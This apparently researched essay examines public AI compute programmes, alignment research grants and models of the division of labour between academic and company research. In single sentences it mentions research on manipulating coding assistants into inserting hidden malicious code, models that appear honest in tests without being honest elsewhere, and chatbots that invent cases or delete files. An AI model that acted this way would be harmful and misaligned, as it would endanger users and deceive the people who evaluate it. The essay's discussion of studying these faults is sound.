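The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers time on existing university and government systems, and credits and software from companies. NSF says the programme has supported more than 800 research projects. It is now becoming permanent, and *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to run it.

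*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the federally supported machines. Five of them have H100-generation chips, 1,360 in total. Researchers can apply at any time with a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A committee with members from every provider, including the companies, then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to have their proposals hidden from the companies, which could matter if they plan to test those companies' models.

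Companies also choose the research topics that some of their contributions support. NSF lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, while Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. This support can be interrupted, as in January 2026, when the cloud services contributed by Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause".

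Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has fewer machines, but one of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, four times as many as the five American systems combined. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects in its first year and that every call for applications was oversubscribed. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a second machine, at Cambridge, as Zenith. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave the same number of chips for April 2026 as for the launch in July 2025.

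The European Union gives researchers time on shared supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, but AI researchers share it with climate scientists, physicists and others. In the United States, New York has set up Empire AI, a computing centre for the state's universities, and NSF has a programme for state and regional hubs.

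### What one allocation can train

Britain's larger allocations would allow academics to run experiments far beyond the means of an ordinary university group. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, with 50,000 to 1.4 million for each project. By comparison, four GPUs running all year provide about 35,000 hours. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 hours through the separate Gateway scheme.

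The table uses the same assumed H100 speed and 40 percent utilisation as the earlier calculations. The GPT-4 figure comes from CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, which estimated in 2024 that training the model would take 64 days at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

| Allocation or training run | GPU hours | Compute (FLOP) | Share of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, largest project | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10²² | 0.05% |
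| Open access, smallest project | 50,000 | 5.5 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| Open access, largest project | 1.4 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7% |
| Entire open access call | 8 million | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | 42% |
| GPT-4 | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 100% |

All the computing power offered in the British call would not have been enough to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But a project of the maximum size could use 15 times the computing power that Epoch AI sets as its threshold for a large-scale model. The call could support only five projects of that size, or 160 of the minimum size.

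Public allocations have grown quickly. CSET estimated that NAIRR's allocations through mid-2024 totaled about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the hardware ran at full speed. By the same measure, one British project with 1.4 million hours of computing time would get about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Many allocations are much smaller. The Nobel prizewinner David Baker received 5,000 hours on a Texas system called Lonestar, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. If these were hours on a single GPU, a group with four similar GPUs could have done the same work in 52 days. An allocation of that size saves time, but it probably doesn't allow researchers to study new kinds of questions.

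### Free computing with preferred topics

Governments can also steer research through their calls for proposals. The NAIRR Pilot's first call, in 2024, gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing, interpretability and resistance to attacks. By January 2026, the focus areas were broader. One combined AI methods for scientific discovery with interpretability, security and trust, and others covered automation, simulation and sensitive data.

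The British call was for science that uses AI. Its priorities were materials, fusion energy, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery, and reviewers scored proposals partly on how well they fitted these priorities. A researcher who wanted to test whether filtering training data makes a model safer would have had to present the work as a contribution to one of them. Some safety researchers use Isambard-AI, but this call gave academics a reason to choose subjects other than safety.

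Many of the people who want public computing aren't AI researchers. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) presented early survey results in which 29 percent of answers were about applying AI to another field and 22 percent were about doing AI research. The number of projects is therefore little evidence of how much choice machine learning researchers have in what they study.

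Selection also favours people with some experience. NAIRR reviewers look for evidence that a team has worked at a similar scale, and the British criteria include previous use of GPUs. This is reasonable, because a beginner could waste a large allocation. But the compute explanation mostly concerns academics who gave up or never started work that needs a lot of computing, and they are the least likely to have that experience. Gateway and NAIRR's three-month start-up projects give them a way to start.

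### Grants for alignment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers money as well as computing power through the Alignment Project, the fund that got about a fifth of its money from OpenAI. The fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13. With £27 million available, the average is about £450,000 per project.

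Applicants had to choose one of the fund's priority areas, which included ways to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions and ways to design systems that don't attempt them. One of the named subjects was computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for formal guarantees, or proofs of impossibility, for methods of scalable oversight.

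UK AISI said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the safety community "currently underrates". Its funding also steers researchers, but towards neglected work. The companies that contributed may have had some influence too. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and the funders already included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The guidance doesn't specify how much those scores counted.

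The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. They are studying, among other things, what a system should remember and what it should forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what a model will learn. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them.

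These projects suggest that a grant can bring new people into alignment research without changing their methods. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method, so the money may have changed how she applied the method more than what she studied. Some of the 800 applicants probably described their existing work in the fund's terms.

Philanthropic funders also specify topics in their calls for proposals. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced about $40 million for technical AI safety research and listed 21 areas it wanted to support.

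An academic who changes subject needs funding that lasts longer than one round. AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who hired a doctoral student hoping for a second award would have to find the money elsewhere.

### Did recipients change topic?

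A limited search found no evaluation that compared what recipients studied before and after an award. The official evidence is mostly totals and success stories. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that access allowed many teams to do research that would otherwise have been difficult or impossible. This may well be true, but such research could include larger experiments on the same subjects, so the statement doesn't show that access changed what the teams studied.

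Some of NSF's examples concern safety. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. A project at Northeastern University will let researchers across the country study the internal workings of large language models. These projects fall under testing and interpretability, which academics were already pursuing. So far, public computing may have helped academics do more of this work without bringing many back to training large models.

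A better test would compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. Reviewers' scores are imprecise, so the two groups should be similar apart from the award. If *Y* is the share of a researcher's papers on alignment three years later, and *c* is the score needed for funding, the estimated effect is

average *Y* just above *c* − average *Y* just below *c*.

For example, if alignment made up 50 percent of papers by grant recipients and 35 percent of papers by shortlisted applicants who received no grant, the estimated effect of a grant would be 15 percentage points. The Alignment Project had 41 shortlisted applicants who received no grant, so a small comparison is possible. The result might understate the effect, because all the shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert.

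Britain's computing call could provide even better evidence. Applicants reviewed one another's proposals, and officials then sorted them into three tiers. The rules allow a partial lottery within the top and middle tiers. If officials used one, winners and losers from the same tier would differ only by chance, as in a randomized medical trial.

However, one call would probably be too small. If 40 percent of successful applicants and 30 percent of unsuccessful ones later trained a model from scratch, a study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The call can fund at most 160 projects. Researchers would have to combine several calls and wait a few years for papers, since the first projects could not start until 24 August 2026.

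Even a perfect lottery for computing time wouldn't capture how the call for proposals influences what academics study, because winners and losers have both already written proposals to fit it. Comparing the two groups measures only the effect of getting the time. To measure the call's effect, researchers could compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers and with the later work of similar academics who didn't apply. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that handles the applications, has the proposals and scores needed to begin.

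### Objections to public computing

Public computing can be useful to academics even if it never matches company spending, because not every useful experiment needs a frontier model. To test a change to a model's training data, a group might do three runs with the change and three without. Doing this with the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model would take about 71,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, not far above the smallest open access allocation. The same runs would take about five years on four A100s. Six runs at Epoch AI's large-scale threshold would take about 550,000 hours on Isambard-AI, still well within the maximum allocation. Academics could at least run these tests, though the results might not apply to the largest models.

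Shortages of engineers and data are harder to fix. The British schemes provide computing time but no money, so a group that wins 1.4 million hours still has to find someone who can keep a job running across hundreds of chips. NAIRR offers training, and some of its providers offer staff support. The Alignment Project can pay salaries. None of these programs gives academics access to companies' records of real conversations, so public computing does little for research on how people use chatbots.

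Much safety research needs hardly any computing power. A theorist working on complexity or incentives may need only a salary and time, so a supercomputer would not widen her choices. For these subjects, grants like those from the Alignment Project are more useful than public computing.

More academic computing could also speed up progress in AI capabilities, including dangerous ones. NAIRR requires researchers to make their results openly available, so companies can use them too. The direct effect is probably small, because public allocations are such a small part of the world's AI computing. Funders can give priority to safety research, as NAIRR did in 2024, but safety research is often hard to separate from capabilities research. Stanford's DPO, for example, was useful both to alignment researchers and to Meta. A rule against funding anything that might improve capabilities would probably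 have excluded it.

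## Is a changed academic agenda a loss or a sensible division of labour?

Leaving a question to companies makes sense if they answer it and share the answer, and if academics then study something that companies neglect. It is a loss if nobody answers the question, or if nobody outside the companies can check the answer. Economists and philosophers have built models that help distinguish these cases, though not with AI in mind.

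### The case for specialisation

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models research as a chain of stages that earns nothing until every stage has succeeded. University scientists choose their own approach, while a company can order its scientists to take the approach that could lead to the next stage. The company has to pay its scientists more, because they value their freedom.

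Let *V* be the value of the finished product and *p* the chance that a stage succeeds if a scientist takes the practical approach. She would choose that approach anyway with probability *α*. The academic wage is *R*, and *z* is what it costs her to work on an approach she likes less. A company therefore has to pay *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. For the last stage, the expected gains are

company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*

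university: *αpV* − *R*

The company does better when *pV* > *z*. For an earlier stage, Π, the value of reaching the next stage, replaces *V*, and the condition is *p*Π > *z*. Π gets smaller with each step back from the finished product, so universities may be better at early stages and companies at late ones, but never the other way round.

Suppose *V* is $10 million, *p* and *α* are both 0.5, *z* is $1 million and *R* is zero to keep the sums simple. The company then pays $0.5 million per stage. The table shows the results in millions of dollars.

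| Stage | Value of success | Gain if a company does it | Gain if a university does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 10.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Second to last | 4.50 | 1.75 | 1.13 |
| Third to last | 1.75 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Fourth to last | 0.44 | −0.28 | 0.11 |

Universities should hand this project over to a company two stages before the end. A company that took over at the fourth-to-last stage would expect to lose money on it.

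Handing research over to companies too early can also reduce its chance of success. In an eight-stage example by Aghion and colleagues, the chance of success is 7.8 percent if universities do the first three stages and 4.4 percent if they do only the first. The company hires only about two scientists for the second stage, because success at that point is still worth little to it. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming that academic scientists cost nothing.

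Academics who ignore the practical approach sometimes open up new lines of research instead. If they have a chance *q* of opening up *m* such lines, each worth *W*, the company does better only when *p*Π > *z* + *qmW*. Companies would ignore these lines because they are too far from a product to justify company wages. This fits Klinger and colleagues' finding that company AI papers cover a narrower range of topics.

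The argument depends on scientists accepting lower pay in exchange for freedom in their research. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of new biology PhDs with several job offers, which suggests a pay difference of roughly 20 to 30 percent. AI researchers who leave universities get a larger raise than that, but much of it probably comes from companies competing for scarce skills.

The transformer fits the model awkwardly, since it came from basic research inside Google, but an extension of the model allows for this. Managers have little reason to supervise a project that is far from making money, so they leave its scientists alone but keep the power to take control, which they use as the payoff approaches. Google DeepMind's move from pure research towards products fits this pattern.

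In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues later used the model to make predictions about mouse genetics. A limited search found no similar test for AI.

### Which stage is alignment research at?

Alignment research includes both early-stage and late-stage work. Collecting human feedback for a chatbot is late-stage work, because the method already works and improves a product within months. Debate, safety by design and the theory of scalable oversight are at an early stage, since nobody knows whether they will work on highly capable AI systems. Academics have largely left large-scale feedback collection to companies and continued to work on theory and small experiments, which is close to the optimal division of labour in the model.

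The history of RLHF fits less well, because company researchers did much of the early work and academics simplified the method later, when companies were already using it in products.

A more serious problem is that alignment research can be worth much less to a company than to everyone else. Aghion and colleagues set aside this older argument for public research to show that universities would be useful even without it. Suppose that the $10 million in the example is the value of preventing harm, and that the company would gain only $0.8 million of it, through a better reputation and fewer lawsuits. Its expected return on the last stage would be $0.4 million, less than the $0.5 million it would pay its scientists. The company would not do the work, even though society's expected net gain would be $4.5 million.

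This describes some of the neglected areas, such as model organisms and multi-agent safety, better than their stage of research does. Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders should back different approaches from the companies, so that safety doesn't depend on one set of methods. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that less profitable projects inside companies will always struggle to compete.

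The division of labour leaves a clear gap in research on models in use. This work is about as close to the product as research can be, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found little of it from either companies or universities.

Alignment also differs from drug development in timing. A company can't sell a drug until it has passed the last stage of testing, but AI companies sell models while much alignment research is still at an early stage. Academics who follow their own interests may therefore produce a good answer too late. This is an argument for more directed research, though not necessarily for leaving it to companies.

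### The capture argument

Specialisation works only if academics are free to choose what companies neglect. Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that they are losing this freedom. In her view, the celebrated advances in AI came mainly from data and computing power that a few companies control, rather than from scientific breakthroughs, so academics who study modern AI depend on those companies. She compares this dependence with the US military's influence on research during the Cold War, when dissenters were sometimes punished. She says critics of technology companies are in a "treacherous position".

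Whittaker's essay explains how criticism could become narrower without disappearing. She writes that companies fund and promote their weakest critics, who often work on AI ethics and take the industry's current form for granted. Such critics might measure whether a hiring model gives women lower scores, but not ask whether employers should use the model at all.

The best-documented cases come from social media. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election. Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content during the study, but reviewers and editors didn't know about them when they assessed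 the work.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article on AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. Such ties do not prove influence, because people can have a conflict of interest without acting on it, as *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) points out.

Whittaker understates how much science contributed to progress in AI. The transformer was a new idea, and the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest needed only two graphics cards. But academics could still depend on companies even if she is wrong about this.

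Her claim about critics is harder to test. If academics with company funding count as co-opted and those without it count as sidelined, no evidence could count against her. A better test would be whether the same academics become less critical after they receive company support. One counter-example is *Gender Shades*, which was co-written by a Microsoft employee and exposed serious errors in a Microsoft product. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves reject a complete separation of companies and universities, because collaboration can give academics data they could not get otherwise.

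### When everyone chooses the same approach

A field can neglect a good idea even if nobody pressures its researchers. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They all choose the method more likely to succeed, and they never find the structure because only the other method would have worked.

Spreading people across approaches makes sense because each extra person on an approach usually adds less than the one before. In one version of Kitcher's model, an approach with *n* people has a *p*(1 − *e*^−*kn*) chance of success, where *p* is the chance with unlimited people and *k* measures how quickly extra people help.

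Suppose four researchers each choose between approaches A and B. If n of them work on an approach, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. If the two chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.563 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.150 | 0.596 |
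| 2 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.574 |

The field does best with three researchers on A and one on B, even though B is only half as promising. Kitcher shows that ambition can keep the researcher on B there. If everyone on a successful approach shares the credit equally, her expected credit is 0.150 on B. If she joined the other three on A, it would be 0.141, a quarter of A's 0.563 chance of success.

Now suppose companies raise the reward for A by 20 percent, through grants or the prospect of a job. Moving to A is then worth 0.169 to her, so she moves, and the field's chance of success falls from 59.6 to 56.3 percent. Any increase above about 7 percent would have had the same effect. A public funder would have to raise the reward for B by more than 12.5 percent to bring her back.

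Companies can also have the opposite effect if they do the research themselves. Suppose ten company researchers already work on A. If the four academics join them, the chance of success is 60 percent, almost exactly what it would be without them. If all four work on B instead, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 71 percent. The academics also have a good reason to choose B, because 14 people would share the credit for A, leaving each with an expected credit of 0.043. Companies would have to make A about 3.5 times as rewarding to stop the first academic from leaving for B.

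This is a good argument for deferring to companies on some questions, but it assumes that the companies publish what they find. If they keep a solution to A secret, the question remains unanswered for everyone else, and the academics have left it to work on B.

Some approaches achieve little until enough people work on them, so a researcher gains nothing by trying one alone. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once could solve this problem. A grant large enough to support a team might do the same.

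### What the model leaves out

Kitcher acknowledges that real researchers, unlike those in the model, don't know the chances of success in advance and differ in talent and interests. He also assumes, to make the algebra easier, that the two methods can't both succeed. Under that assumption, the 3–1 and 2–2 splits in the example would be equally good, at 67.5 percent, and putting everyone on A would still be worse.

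Later philosophers have modelled the division of labour differently. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project page by Michael Weisberg, describes a model in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn how good each one is only by trying it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* reviews several such models and concludes that many of the benefits come from differences between researchers. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that a good division also depends on institutions, not just on individuals pursuing their own interests. In AI, these institutions include the conferences that accept papers and the agencies that award computing time.

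The example also leaves out the compute gap. An academic may work on B because she can't afford A, whatever the rewards. Work on one approach may also help the other, as when interpretability research reveals a fault in a training method.

For alignment, Kitcher's most important omission is uncertainty about whether a method has worked. He assumes everyone can recognise a correct answer, but a training method may make a model appear honest in tests without making it honest elsewhere. Researchers could then credit A and stop working on B, although neither had solved the problem.

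### Agreement and independent replication

Five papers that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if they all use the same flawed test, or if the researchers' employer decides which results to publish. This matters in alignment research because companies often control the models, the data and the decision to publish.

Suppose a new safety method has a 20 percent chance of working. A study has an 80 percent chance of giving a favourable result if the method works, and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. One favourable study then raises the chance that the method works to 80 percent.

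If a company privately runs five independent versions of the study and publishes only a favourable one, the chance of at least one false success when the method doesn't work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. A reader who knows this should put the chance that the method works at only about 53 percent. If outsiders then repeat the study once, and would publish the result either way, a success raises that chance to 95 percent and a failure lowers it to 19 percent, about where it started.

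Researchers can influence a result without inventing data, through the standard of proof they choose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare Meta's research on the benefits of its platforms with its joint research on possible harms. One study of well-being used a significance threshold of *p* < 0.1. In the election research, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a *p*-value of 0.015. The researchers judged this result not significant because correcting for the many outcomes they tested raised the *p*-value to 0.076. The correction is good practice, but the result would still have counted as significant under the threshold used in the well-being study.

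Replication helps most when outsiders also choose their own tests and data. In an earlier project, Meta gave academics a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences the company had identified. Researchers discovered the error only after producing several papers. Anyone who reran their analysis on the same data would have made the same mistake.

A limited search found no study of how often outsiders have reproduced companies' alignment results. Closed models and missing code make replication difficult, and a student may get little credit for confirming what a company has announced. Other companies can also replicate results. Rivals have a reason to find faults in each other's models, although they share an interest in making the industry look safe.

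### Can companies find their own faults?

Companies have strong reasons to look for faults in their models. A company loses business when its chatbot invents legal cases or deletes a customer's files, and it can build a better product if it understands the fault. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge these incentives and add that companies can study how a whole system behaves with large numbers of users, which academics rarely can. Some companies also publish uncomfortable results, as Anthropic has done with model organisms.

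These incentives are weaker when customers can't see a risk or when the harm falls on other people. A company loses little if its model slightly reduces trust in everything people read online. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that regulators may not understand the risks well enough to set good rules, and that companies may gain more from releasing a model first than from testing it longer.

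A company may also want to find a fault without wanting others to know about it. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice the damage to workers' lungs, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and Exxon made accurate climate predictions in the late 1970s. They did not disclose their findings, because no remedy would have protected their profits. AI companies may behave better, and many of their faults are easier to fix. But unless someone independent has looked, outsiders cannot tell whether a company found nothing or kept quiet about what it found.
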